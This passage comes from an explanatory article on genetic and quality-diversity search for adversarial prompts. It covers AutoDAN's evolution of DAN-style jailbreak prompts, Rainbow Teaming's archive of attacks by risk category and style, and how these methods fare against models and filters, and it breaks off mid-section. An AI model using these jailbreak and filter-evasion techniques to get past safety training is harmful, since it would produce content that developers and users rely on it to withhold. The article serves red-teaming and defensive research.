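# Genetic and quality-diversity search for adversarial prompts: what selection finds and how it serves defence

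## What red-teaming and evolutionary search are

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developers can measure and fix the failures. With a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the input is a text called a prompt, and a failure is a reply that the developers meant to prevent. Until about 2022, people did most of this searching by hand. Programs now do much of it, and one family of them is modelled on biological evolution. These programs keep a population of prompts, vary them, try each on a model, and create the next batch from the ones that cause failures. Genetic algorithms such as AutoDAN use this method to improve a prompt towards one goal, while quality-diversity searches such as Rainbow Teaming use it to collect different kinds of attacks.

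### Refusals and the prompts that get past them

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge amount of writing, some of it abusive, false or dangerous, so developers add a second stage called safety training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one version, from the AI company Anthropic. People talked with a model and tried to make it behave badly, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two possible replies. The team used those choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness. They then trained the chatbot to give replies with good scores, using reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to earn more reward.

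The user sees only the refusal, in which the model declines the request, usually with an apology. Refusals make a model less helpful, and a model can be harmless simply by never helping. In the Anthropic experiments, the version that was hardest to attack generated sixteen replies each time and showed only the two with the best harmlessness scores. Much of its safety seemed to come from evasive answers.

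An adversarial prompt is an input that someone writes or finds to make a model produce output it was trained to withhold, or get wrong something it was trained to get right. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) includes incorrect answers as well as unsafe ones, so a trivia question whose odd wording leads a model to name the wrong capital city is also adversarial. The model under test is called the target.

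Developers look for such prompts because the public will find them otherwise. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but still had to take it down in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Developers can also use the failures they find to make models safer. The preference data for Anthropic's safety training came from red-team attacks.

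Red-teaming exercises usually report an attack success rate, the share of tested prompts whose responses a stated judge counts as failures. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and in early work it was often a list of phrases. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, an attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The list also included "Hello!", so any reply containing that greeting counted as a refusal.

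A success rate means little unless we know which judge produced it. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 520 replies from one model to several automated judges. One judge put the rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. Human raters also disagree with each other. When several raters scored the same conversations for Ganguli and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

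### From hand-written to machine-written tests

The Anthropic exercise was large for its time, with 324 crowdworkers producing 38,961 attacks, and it shows the limits of manual testing fairly well. Roughly 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks. Some workers wrote one template sentence and submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained on Python programs. The researchers' own informal tests also found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues called the approach "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale.

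Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, goes further and claims that human testers converge on similar patterns, but offers no measurement of this. The crowdworker data fit the claim, but the pay scheme probably explains part of the repetition, since workers who finished more conversations earned more.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was an early large attempt to have a language model write the test questions. A chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. With no training for the task, the question-writer produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. That gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing the tests by hand. The team then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for offensive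 replies and penalising it for straying too far from its original way of writing. Weakening the penalty raised the success rate but reduced variety. At the weakest setting, more than 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the question-writer kept asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The method had no way to reach a high success rate and keep its variety.

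*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that this narrowing persists in recent trained attackers. Updating the target during training only delayed the loss of diversity, and the runs with and without an adapting target had converged by the 24th round.

A second line of work, older than the DeepMind paper, searches for disruptive strings of characters rather than whole sentences. It dates back to at least 2019, but the early methods struggled to break safety-trained models reliably. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses a model's internal gradients to choose, token by token, a string that makes the model more likely to comply. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads.) Strings found on small open models also worked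 on some closed chatbots of 2023, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. However, the method needs access to the internals of at least one model, and it produces what Mitra calls uninterpretable token sequences, which give a safety team little idea of what to repair.

Human testers remain necessary. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, argues that automated systems still do worse than people where a realistic prompt depends on idiom and cultural norms. Automation lets a tester cover a wider range of prompts, which is a large part of the job. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described red-teaming as a hard exploration challenge. Researchers have used evolutionary computation on problems of that type for decades.

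### One generation of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm repeats three steps on a population of candidate solutions. Variation makes new candidates from old ones, either by mutation, which makes a small change to one parent, or by crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Evaluation gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. Selection keeps the fitter candidates and discards the rest, and the survivors become the parents for the next round.

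A simple word game shows how evolutionary search works. The target word is PLANT, nonsense strings are allowed, and fitness is the number of letters in the correct place. The starting population is GRANT (3), PLUMB (2), SHIRT (1) and MOUSE (0), with an average fitness of 1.5. The two fittest become parents and have three offspring.

| New string | How it arises | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| PRANT | crossover: first letter of PLUMB, last four of GRANT | 4 |
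| GLUMB | crossover: first letter of GRANT, last four of PLUMB | 1 |
| GRAFT | mutation: one letter of GRANT changes | 2 |

Selection keeps the best four of the seven strings: PRANT (4), GRANT (3), PLUMB (2) and GRAFT (2). The average has risen to 2.75 in one generation. In the next, a crossover of PLUMB and GRANT would complete the word if it happened to cut after the second letter. Blind guessing would have to search 26⁵ possible strings, nearly 12 million.

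The loop in this example used only a score for each candidate and no knowledge of how the scoring works. The same method can therefore work on a model whose internals are closed, provided that the score comes from the model's replies. In a prompt search, a language model that rewrites existing prompts (the mutator) usually replaces the random letter swap, and a judge's verdict replaces the letter count.

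Selection also spread a wrong letter. At the start, one string in four had R as its second letter, and after one round of selection three in four had it. The R spread because it sat next to correct letters, an effect geneticists call hitchhiking. A population selected on a single score tends to fill up with relatives of its early winners and to inherit their faults, much as the DeepMind question-writer came to produce many questions about invisibility.

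### Why a single objective can trap a search

This hardly matters for the word game, because there is one right answer and any route to it will do. A red team, however, needs a collection of different attacks. A thousand variants of one successful attack reveal only one weakness, and a model that learns to resist them may remain vulnerable to everything else.

Variety is also useful when only one answer counts. Suppose the word game now requires every string to be an English word. The target is FIVE and the search has reached FOUR, which has one letter right. Correcting any one of the other letters gives FIUR, FOVR or FOUE, none of which is a word, so a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck. One route to the target is FOUR, FOUL, FOIL, FAIL, FALL, FILL, FILE, FIVE, but its first four changes don't raise the score. Words like FOIL and FALL are stepping stones, which this route needs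 even though they score no better than FOUR.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, discuss the harder case, in which a search must first move away from the goal to reach it. Their example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first to escape. They call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to find a path to the goal in reasonable time, and they suspect that ambitious goals are deceptive more often than modest ones.

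Their remedy was to take the objective out of selection altogether. Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from what has come before. The program keeps an archive of past behaviours that were novel when they first appeared, and scores each new candidate x by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

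With k = 2, a candidate that lies 3 and 5 units from its two nearest neighbours scores 4, the average of those distances. A candidate in a crowded region scores close to zero, however good it is by other measures.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a hard maze with dead ends close to the exit. The conventional search rewarded robots for finishing near the exit. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before, and checked for success only to know when to stop. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. The conventional search solved it in three (a later passage of the paper gives four), and a control that selected at random solved it in four. In this maze, rewarding robots for finishing near the exit worked no better than selecting them at random.

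The same paper also shows where novelty search fails. When the experimenters removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the conventional search. The robots had too many new places to end up, nearly all of them useless for finding the exit. The results also depend on how the search measures difference. A very coarse measure that divided the maze into just four zones still led to reliable solutions. But when the experimenters described each robot only by its distance from the exit, which lumps together robots in separate corridors, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

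Language is presumably more like the maze without walls, since a search for novelty alone could forever collect new prompts that the model answers well. Quality-diversity search brings back the score, but only to compare candidates of the same kind. Each candidate x has a fitness f(x) and a descriptor d(x), a set of features such as topic and style. An ordinary optimiser looks for the single x with the highest f(x), while a quality-diversity search looks for the best x with d(x) = z for every descriptor value z. Suppose trivia questions are sorted by topic (geography or chess) and style (formal or slang). The optimiser returns one question that the model gets wrong, and the quality-diversity search tries to return four, one for each combination, choosing the question that most reliably makes the model fail. A weak slang question about chess can survive without beating a strong formal one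 about geography, and it may later lead to something better. Rainbow Teaming applies this scheme to adversarial prompts using an earlier algorithm called MAP-Elites.

Designers choose the topics and styles, write the mutator's instructions and decide what the judge counts as a failure. An archive with every cell full may therefore show only that each kind of attack on their list has at least one working example. So the first question about these systems is whether selection ever finds failures that nobody specified.

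The second question is whether the same process can serve defence. Samvelyan (2024) says in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that Rainbow Teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. A collection of working attacks shows where a model is weak and could be used as training data. It is harder to establish whether a model trained on those attacks becomes safer against ones that the search never found.

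## How AutoDAN's genetic algorithm improves a prompt

AutoDAN runs the same loop as the word game in the previous section, but its population consists of paragraphs of English. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, set out to combine two kinds of attack that already existed. Chatbot users had written prompts by hand that got past refusals. The best known were a series called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which asked the model to play a character with no restrictions. These prompts read naturally, but someone had to write each one, and they tended to lose their effect as developers updated the models. GCG needed no human writer but produced gibberish. AutoDAN starts from a DAN-style prompt and improves it automatically. (An unrelated method that uses gradients has the same name, so "AutoDAN" in a table of results doesn't always mean the genetic algorithm.)

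### Scoring a prompt by how the reply begins

Each input to the target combines a request from a fixed list with a passage of text, and the algorithm evolves only the passage. In a harmless version, the request could be "What is the capital of Australia?" and the passage a few sentences about a quiz. The algorithm would then search for the quiz description that makes the model most likely to answer "Sydney".

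GPT-4 creates the first population by rewording a single human-written passage many times, so every prompt AutoDAN produces derives from one person's idea. Liu and colleagues wanted to stay close to a text that already worked some of the time while giving selection enough variety to work with. Their ablation, which adds one component at a time to a basic version of the algorithm, shows that starting from the human-written passage accounts for a good part of the success.

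The algorithm then needs a fitness score for each passage. A harmful request has many possible answers, so there is no single correct reply to compare against. AutoDAN instead fixes a short opening in which the model agrees to help, and measures how probable the target finds that opening. If the opening consists of the tokens r₁ to r_k, the passage is J and the request is Q, the fitness is

S(J) = log P(r₁ | J, Q) + log P(r₂ | J, Q, r₁) + … + log P(r_k | J, Q, r₁, …, r_{k−1})

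The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reply begins with exactly those tokens. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Their product is 0.18, so the score is about −1.71. If a rewording raises the middle probability to 0.8, the product doubles to 0.36 and the score rises to about −1.02.

This kind of score measures progress that someone reading the replies would miss. If one passage gets the model to agree once in a million tries and another once in a thousand, the model will refuse nearly every time with either, and a judge who sees only the text will mark both as failures. The log-likelihoods of agreement are about −13.8 and −6.9, so the second passage scores much higher and the algorithm can breed from it. Counting correct letters measured partial progress in the same way in the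 word game.

However, computing the score requires the probability of every token in the opening. AutoDAN therefore needs a model that the tester can run directly, even though it doesn't use gradients. This is why Liu and colleagues describe their main experiments as white-box, meaning with access to the model's internals. An agreeing opening is also only a proxy for a harmful answer, since a model can agree and then say nothing useful.

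### From one generation to the next

AutoDAN first copies the best-scoring prompts into the next generation unchanged. In the paper's experiments, this elite was 10% of the population. The best score therefore can't get worse from one generation to the next, even if every new variant scores lower.

For the remaining places, the algorithm draws parents at random, with better odds for fitter prompts. The odds come from the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

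P(choose Jᵢ) = e^S(Jᵢ) / [e^S(J₁) + e^S(J₂) + … + e^S(Jₙ)]

where n is the number of prompts in the draw. Three prompts with scores of −1, −2 and −3 give the following odds.

| Score S | e^S | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.24 |
| −3 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

The middle column adds up to 0.553, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. Since S is the logarithm of a probability, e^S is the probability, so a prompt that makes the agreeing opening twice as likely gets picked twice as often. The weakest prompt still has a 9% chance on each draw, so a useful sentence in a poor prompt may survive and end up in a better one.

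The program then pairs the chosen parents, and each pair has a 50% chance of exchanging sentences. For an exchange, it splits both texts into sentences, cuts them at random points and decides with even odds whether to swap each stretch between cuts. For example, the parents might be A1 A2 A3 A4 A5 and B1 B2 B3 B4 B5, with cuts after the first and third sentences. If only the middle stretch is swapped, the offspring are A1 B2 B3 A4 A5 and B1 A2 A3 B4 B5. Both parents are rewordings of the same original, so their second sentences probably serve much the same purpose, whereas swapping sentences between unrelated paragraphs would usually produce nonsense.

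After the exchange, each offspring has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewords it in the same way as it made the first population. Nearly all the variation after the first generation therefore comes from recombining existing sentences. The run ends when the target's reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, or after 100 iterations, so AutoDAN doesn't look for the best prompt once it has found one that gets past the refusal.

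### Why the one-level version stalled

Liu and colleagues call the algorithm described so far AutoDAN-GA. When they plotted its progress, the score stopped improving and stayed flat, which they took as a sign that the search was stuck in a local minimum. (They plot the loss, which is the fitness with its sign reversed, so the search is trying to reach a low point.)

Ten prompts of five sentences each contain ten versions of each sentence, and swapping sentences between prompts can produce up to 10⁵, or 100,000, different prompts. But selection keeps removing versions, and mutation rarely adds any. Once only two versions of each sentence remain, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible prompts. The search can soon try them all, and the best may still contain a badly chosen word that swapping whole sentences cannot fix.

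The second version, AutoDAN-HGA (H for "hierarchical"), adds a search over words. It scores each word by the average fitness of all the prompts that contain it, leaving out very common words and proper nouns. Suppose three prompts score −1, −2 and −3. If "respond" appears only in the first two, it scores −1.5, and if "reply" appears only in the third, it scores −3. The algorithm keeps a list of the highest-scoring words and uses them to replace near-synonyms in other prompts, so the third prompt may have its "reply" changed to "respond". To smooth out noise, it averages each word's new score with its score from the previous round. If "respond" previously scored −2.5, its new score is −2. The program runs five rounds of word changes for every round of sentence exchange.

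Under this method, a word's score depends partly on the other words in the prompts where it appears. "Respond" may have had no effect on how the first two prompts scored, and "reply" may be in the third only by chance. This is the same hitchhiking that spread the letter R through the word game. The algorithm never tests a word on its own, and averaging over the population can only partly correct the problem, because the prompts are closely related and share most of their wording.

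### Results on the models of 2023

For the main test, Liu and colleagues used AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They evolved a separate prompt for each request. They targeted three small open models: Vicuna 7B, Guanaco 7B and Llama 2 7B chat. Llama 2 ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The table gives the share of replies with no refusal phrase.

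| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompt | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% |
| GCG | 97.1% | 98.1% | 45.4% |
| AutoDAN, one level | 97.3% | 98.3% | 56.2% |
| AutoDAN, two levels | 97.7% | 98.5% | 60.8% |

The methods can be compared usefully only on Llama 2, because every automated attack succeeded so often on Vicuna and Guanaco that there was almost no room for one to beat another. On Llama 2, the full algorithm started with a prompt that worked about 2.3% of the time and produced prompts that worked on 60% of requests. The word-level search added under five percentage points on Llama 2 and under half a point on the other models, which is less than the flat curve of the one-level version might suggest.

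Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply answered the request. By this measure, AutoDAN's lead on Llama 2 grew, to 65.6% against 43.1% for GCG, but on Guanaco GCG led with 97.5% against 93.7%. The claim that AutoDAN beats GCG therefore depends mainly on the Llama 2 result. The one-level version of AutoDAN also scored slightly higher than the two-level version on Vicuna and Guanaco.

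The search took about 12 minutes per request on a single data-centre processor, compared with about 15 for GCG. At that speed the whole list takes a little over four days, and the paper lists running time as a limitation. A tester can save some of that time by reusing prompts, since a prompt evolved for one request can also work on others. When the team tried each prompt on the next 20 requests in the list, it worked 81.0% of the time on Vicuna and 28.1% on Llama 2, compared with 30.6% and 12.9% for GCG's strings.

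Because AutoDAN's prompts read like ordinary prose, they also got past simple filters that reject improbable strings of text, which stopped many of GCG's.

### Transfer to other models

AutoDAN needs token probabilities, so its use against a closed model depends on transfer, the success of a prompt against a model it was not evolved on. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 72.9% of the time and on Guanaco 73.1%, compared with 13.7% and 11.5% for GCG's strings. Prompts evolved on Vicuna or Guanaco worked on Llama 2 only 6.4% of the time. Success depended far more on the target model than on the model used to evolve the prompt. On Guanaco, for instance, prompts from Vicuna worked 70.6% of the time and those from Llama 2 worked 73.1%.

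AutoDAN's prompts worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, both closed models from OpenAI. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in 65.8% of cases, and prompts evolved on Vicuna worked in 70.8%. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the success rate was 0.8%. GCG did worse on both models.

Liu and colleagues suspect that meaningful text transfers better because it doesn't overfit to the details of one model, as a string chosen by gradients can. Some of the transfer between Vicuna and Guanaco probably also comes from the text that all of AutoDAN's prompts descend from. People had already found that this text worked on chatbots, and it succeeded about a third of the time on those two models without any changes. It doesn't explain the transfer to GPT-3.5, where it worked only 0.4% of the time. OpenAI may have trained that model against the well-known wording,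 in which case rewording it would have made the attack work again, but the experiments can't confirm this.

Liu and colleagues also admit that the algorithm performed poorly against Llama 2 when the model had a robust system prompt. They compare this to vanishing gradients, where the learning signal in neural network training becomes too weak to use. Something similar might happen in the genetic algorithm because, under the softmax formula, only the differences between scores affect the probabilities of selection. Scores of −11, −12 and −13 give the same probabilities as −1, −2 and −3. But if a strict system prompt makes every candidate fail almost equally, with scores of −20.0, −20.1 and −20.2, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Selection is then close to random, and the population drifts without improving.

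### Other single-objective searches

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper's *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023), published a month before AutoDAN, describes a genetic search with nearly the opposite design. Its initial population was random tokens rather than human-written text. It selected parents by tournament, drawing two candidates at random and keeping the fitter one. The goal was a single string that would work when attached to any request, so each candidate was scored on a fresh random sample of 50 requests.

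Their fitness score used only the text of the reply. A separate model converted the reply and an agreeing sentence into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and the score was the similarity between the two vectors. This works on a closed model, but the runs used between 50,000 and 150,000 queries.

With the best of three vector models, Lapid and colleagues report average success rates of 95.5% on Vicuna and 98.7% on Llama 2 7B chat. The Llama 2 figure isn't comparable with AutoDAN's 60.8% because Lapid and colleagues measured success differently. They instructed the target to open its reply with one of two set phrases, one agreeing and one declining, and counted an attack as successful if the agreeing phrase appeared without a refusal. Llama 2 met that test 16.3% of the time without any attack. The evolved strings were also gibberish, and Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that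 a filter might detect them.

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, presents AutoDAN as an extension of this work. Later methods it lists include Semantic Mirror Jailbreak, which selects for similarity in meaning as well as success, and LLM-Virus, which uses a language model for variation to improve transfer. GPTFuzzer, another related method from 2023, is based on fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program mutated inputs until one makes it crash.

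*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) groups AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer with two later systems, EvoTox and ToxSearch. The later two keep a population of prompts but get their fitness scores from an outside moderation system that rates the target's reply. In *ToxSearch* (2025), one language model writes new prompts by mutation and crossover, the target answers them, and Google's Perspective API rates each answer from 0 to 1 on qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat. One of those ratings can serve as the fitness score. The later version that Shelar and Desell tested multiplies the rating by 0.85 if the answer looks like a refusal, so a rating of 0.60 becomes 0.51.

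These systems solve part of the problem with AutoDAN's score, because they rate the content of the whole reply and need no access to token probabilities. But they lose the score's early signal of progress. A firm refusal is rarely toxic, so two prompts that are both firmly refused will get similarly low ratings, even if the second came much closer to success.

### AutoDAN on models of 2025

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoDAN and dozens of other attacks on recent models, using a stricter judge than the original AutoDAN paper did. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success.

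| Target | AutoDAN success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 22.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64.5% |

The average is about 24%. Wang and colleagues suggest that leading developers have become better at recognising fixed, repeatable attack patterns, and DAN prompts are among the most familiar. But the researchers also ran every attack using only the models' replies, so AutoDAN lacked the log-likelihood score its original design depends on. Its low results therefore reflect a weaker version of the method as well as better-defended models.

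Despite the low figures, these models were vulnerable to other attacks. EvoSynth, a newer system that evolves attacks as code, succeeded at least 74% of the time on each of the ten. AutoDAN-R, a 2025 method that uses extra computation on each attack, reached 70.5% on GPT-5.2.

*OpenRT*'s figures are hard to reconcile with those in *Safe2Harm* (2025), which compared a new attack with AutoDAN. *Safe2Harm* reports AutoDAN success rates of 39% to 52% on GPT-5, depending on the set of requests, while *OpenRT* found 8% on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have improved its defences between versions, but the gap is so wide that differences in how each team adapted and judged the attack probably contributed too. On small open models, where the original algorithm can run as designed, *Safe2Harm* reports success rates for AutoDAN of 52% to 84% on Qwen3 4B and 17% to 28% on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

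Products can also use a safety classifier to check the model's input, its output, or both. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested several classifiers on AutoDAN's prompts. The average pass rate across classifiers ranged from 17% to 35% on five open models, so filters trained to recognise harmful content stopped most of the prompts that a simple check for improbable text would let through.

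In *MechAudit-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on 40 attacks, including AutoDAN. The detector reads the target's internal activity instead of its text. It caught more than half of the attempts for every attack, with false alarms on 0.7% of harmless inputs. Guo and colleagues assumed that attackers wouldn't try to avoid the detector, so they didn't test a genetic search whose fitness score included the detector's verdict.

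## How Rainbow Teaming fills an archive with different attacks

AutoDAN evolves one prompt at a time, so a red team that wants a hundred different attacks needs another kind of search. Samvelyan and colleagues released Rainbow Teaming in February 2024 and presented it later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They built it on MAP-Elites, an algorithm first used on robots and small neural networks.

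### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, gave the first detailed description of this quality-diversity search, called MAP-Elites. In one of their examples, an engineer wants a fast robot and also wants to know how speed depends on height and weight. MAP-Elites divides height and weight into bands and makes a grid with one cell for each combination, such as tall and heavy. It then looks for the fastest robot in each cell.

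In the notation used earlier, a solution x is the robot's blueprint, its fitness f(x) is the robot's speed, and its descriptor d(x) is the robot's height and weight. The grid is the archive, and each cell holds at most one solution, called an elite. The whole algorithm fits in a few lines:

```
start with an empty archive
repeat for a fixed number of iterations:
    for the first G iterations:  x' = a random solution
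    after that:                  x  = a random elite from the archive
                                 x' = a changed copy of x
    z = d(x')        (find the cell)
    p = f(x')        (measure the fitness)
    if cell z is empty, or its elite has a fitness below p:
        put x' in cell z
return the archive
```

The last step compares a new robot only with the elite in the same cell. Suppose the fastest tall robot so far runs at 9 km/h and the fastest short one at 2 km/h. A new short robot that runs at 3 km/h enters the archive, but a new tall one that runs at 8 km/h doesn't. AutoDAN's selection would have favoured the tall robot, because all its candidates compete with each other. MAP-Elites also gives every elite the same chance of becoming a parent, so the slow short robot has as many offspring on average as the fast tall one.

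The archive fills up because an offspring can land in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on neural networks that recognised patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". They sorted the networks by how much wiring they used and how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, an older diversity search and random sampling on all four of their measures. Its best networks also outperformed those from the conventional algorithm, which selected only for performance. Most elites had parents from the same region of the grid, but when Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four elites, the lines of descent often passed through many distant cells. They called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment.

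They also point out that a cell may stay empty either because no robot with that height and weight is possible or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell in an archive of attacks is similarly ambiguous, since the model may be robust to that kind of attack or the search may have been too weak.

### From football positions to prompts

Samvelyan describes in his thesis how an earlier system, MADRID, used MAP-Elites to find weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. Each solution was a starting position for the players and the ball. A grid divided the pitch into 160 cells, and the ball's coordinates directly determined which cell a position belonged to. MADRID made new positions by shifting the players and the ball slightly at random. It found positions from which TiZero scored own goals or misjudged the offside rule.

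Random changes to a sentence usually produce nonsense, and there is no simple way to measure whether a text is slang, so Rainbow Teaming uses language models for most steps. In the safety experiments, the grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as slang, role play and misspellings. The program starts by writing a set of prompts from scratch.

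1. The program draws a parent prompt from the archive, with equal odds for each.
2. It chooses a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
3. The mutator rewrites the parent once for each feature, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style. (A filter drops results that are too similar to the parent.)
4. The target answers the new prompt.
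5. The judge compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the destination cell, and picks the more harmful one.
6. If the new reply wins, the new prompt takes over the cell. If the cell was empty, the new prompt goes in without a comparison.

The mutator and the judge were both versions of Llama 2 70B, a larger model from the same family as one of the targets. The judge received the replies but not the prompts. Language models sometimes favour an answer because of where it appears, so the program collected several verdicts, swapping the order of the replies between them, and took the majority.

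Rainbow Teaming identifies weak cells by giving each prompt a fitness score, F. This is the probability that the reply to the prompt is unsafe, as estimated by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Fitness influences only which cell a new prompt is aimed at, while the judge's comparison decides which prompt stays there. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons partly because scores have a ceiling. When two prompts both score 1.0, a comparison can still show which reply is worse, so the search can keep improving a cell that already contains a working attack.

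### Choosing the cell before writing the prompt

MAP-Elites makes a new solution and then determines which cell it belongs to. *DéjàQ* (2026) follows the same order when it evolves questions for training language models. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first, then uses the mutator to write a prompt of that kind and stores the result there.

With the original order, a classifier would have to assign each new prompt to one of ten risk categories and one of ten attack styles. A misclassified prompt could end up in the wrong cell and replace an elite of a different kind. Rainbow Teaming doesn't need the classifier because it specifies the category and style when it requests each prompt.

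Choosing the cell first also helps fill every column of the grid, because a mutator with no assigned style might keep writing role-play attacks and never use slang. It also lets the program focus on the cells that most need new attacks.

The drawback is that a cell's label records what the program requested, which may differ from what the mutator wrote. If the mutator fails to use slang when instructed to, the archive still lists the prompt as slang. One of the paper's two measures of success would catch a similar mistake in the risk category, because Llama Guard counts an attack as successful only if the reply breaks the rule for that cell's category. The paper has no equivalent check for style.

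Mouret and Clune explained that their algorithm couldn't go directly to a chosen cell because many blueprints can produce robots of the same height and weight, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. A language model that can follow a request such as "ask this in slang" removes much of that difficulty. The search still has to find a prompt that works, so Rainbow Teaming returns to the same cell many times.

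### Two iterations on a grid of trivia questions

Samvelyan and colleagues also used their method to find trivia questions that Llama 2 7B gets wrong. They sorted the questions by topic, length and question word (who, what, where or when). A larger model, Llama 2 70B, answered the same questions. A question entered the archive with a fitness of 1 if the judge decided that it was factual and that the larger model had the better answer. A question that failed this test entered with a fitness of 0.1 if its cell was empty, so that it could serve as a parent later. The program discarded the rest.

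The example below follows these rules on a grid with two topics and two question words. The questions and answers are invented.

| Cell | At the start | After two iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Geography, what | "What is the capital of Australia?" (1) | unchanged |
| Geography, where | "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" (0.1) | unchanged |
| Food, what | "What is the main ingredient of hummus?" (0.1) | "What country does Hawaiian pizza come from?" (1) |
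| Food, where | empty | "Where was Vegemite invented?" (0.1) |

At the start, the target wrongly answers "Sydney" to the question about Australia and gets the other two right.

In the first iteration, the program chooses the empty cell (food, where) as the destination and draws the Australian question as the parent. The mutator changes the topic to food, which gives "What is Vegemite made from?", and then changes the question word, which gives "Where was Vegemite invented?" The target correctly answers "Australia". The attack fails, but the program still stores the question in the cell, with a fitness of 0.1, because the cell was empty.

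In the second iteration, the destination is the hummus question's cell (food, what), and the Vegemite question happens to be the parent. The topic is already food, so the mutator's first rewrite changes only the subject, to "Where was Hawaiian pizza invented?" The second rewrite changes the wording to "What country does Hawaiian pizza come from?" The target answers "the United States," the larger model correctly answers "Canada," and the judge selects the larger model's answer. The new question replaces the one about hummus.

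The Vegemite question never fooled the target, but it was a stepping stone to a question that did.

In the real experiment, Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the grid and reached an average fitness of 0.91. Since each question scores either 1 or 0.1, this works out at about nine successful questions for every ten cells. In one of the paper's examples, the target said that the ship in *Moby-Dick* was the USS Enterprise. (The larger model correctly answered "Pequod".)

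### The sign in the sampling formula

The paper says that the program favours destination cells with low fitness. However, its pseudocode gives the probability of choosing cell z as

P(z) ∝ e^(F[z]/t)

where F[z] is the fitness of the prompt in the cell and t is a setting called the temperature, which was 0.1 in the experiments. (The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".) A higher fitness makes this expression larger, so the formula favours strong cells. AutoDAN uses a similar formula to favour fitter parents. To favour weak cells, the exponent needs a minus sign:

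P(z) ∝ e^(−F[z]/t)

The starting grid from the trivia example shows how much the sign matters. The table gives the empty cell a fitness of 0 and leaves out the rule that the destination must differ from the parent's cell.

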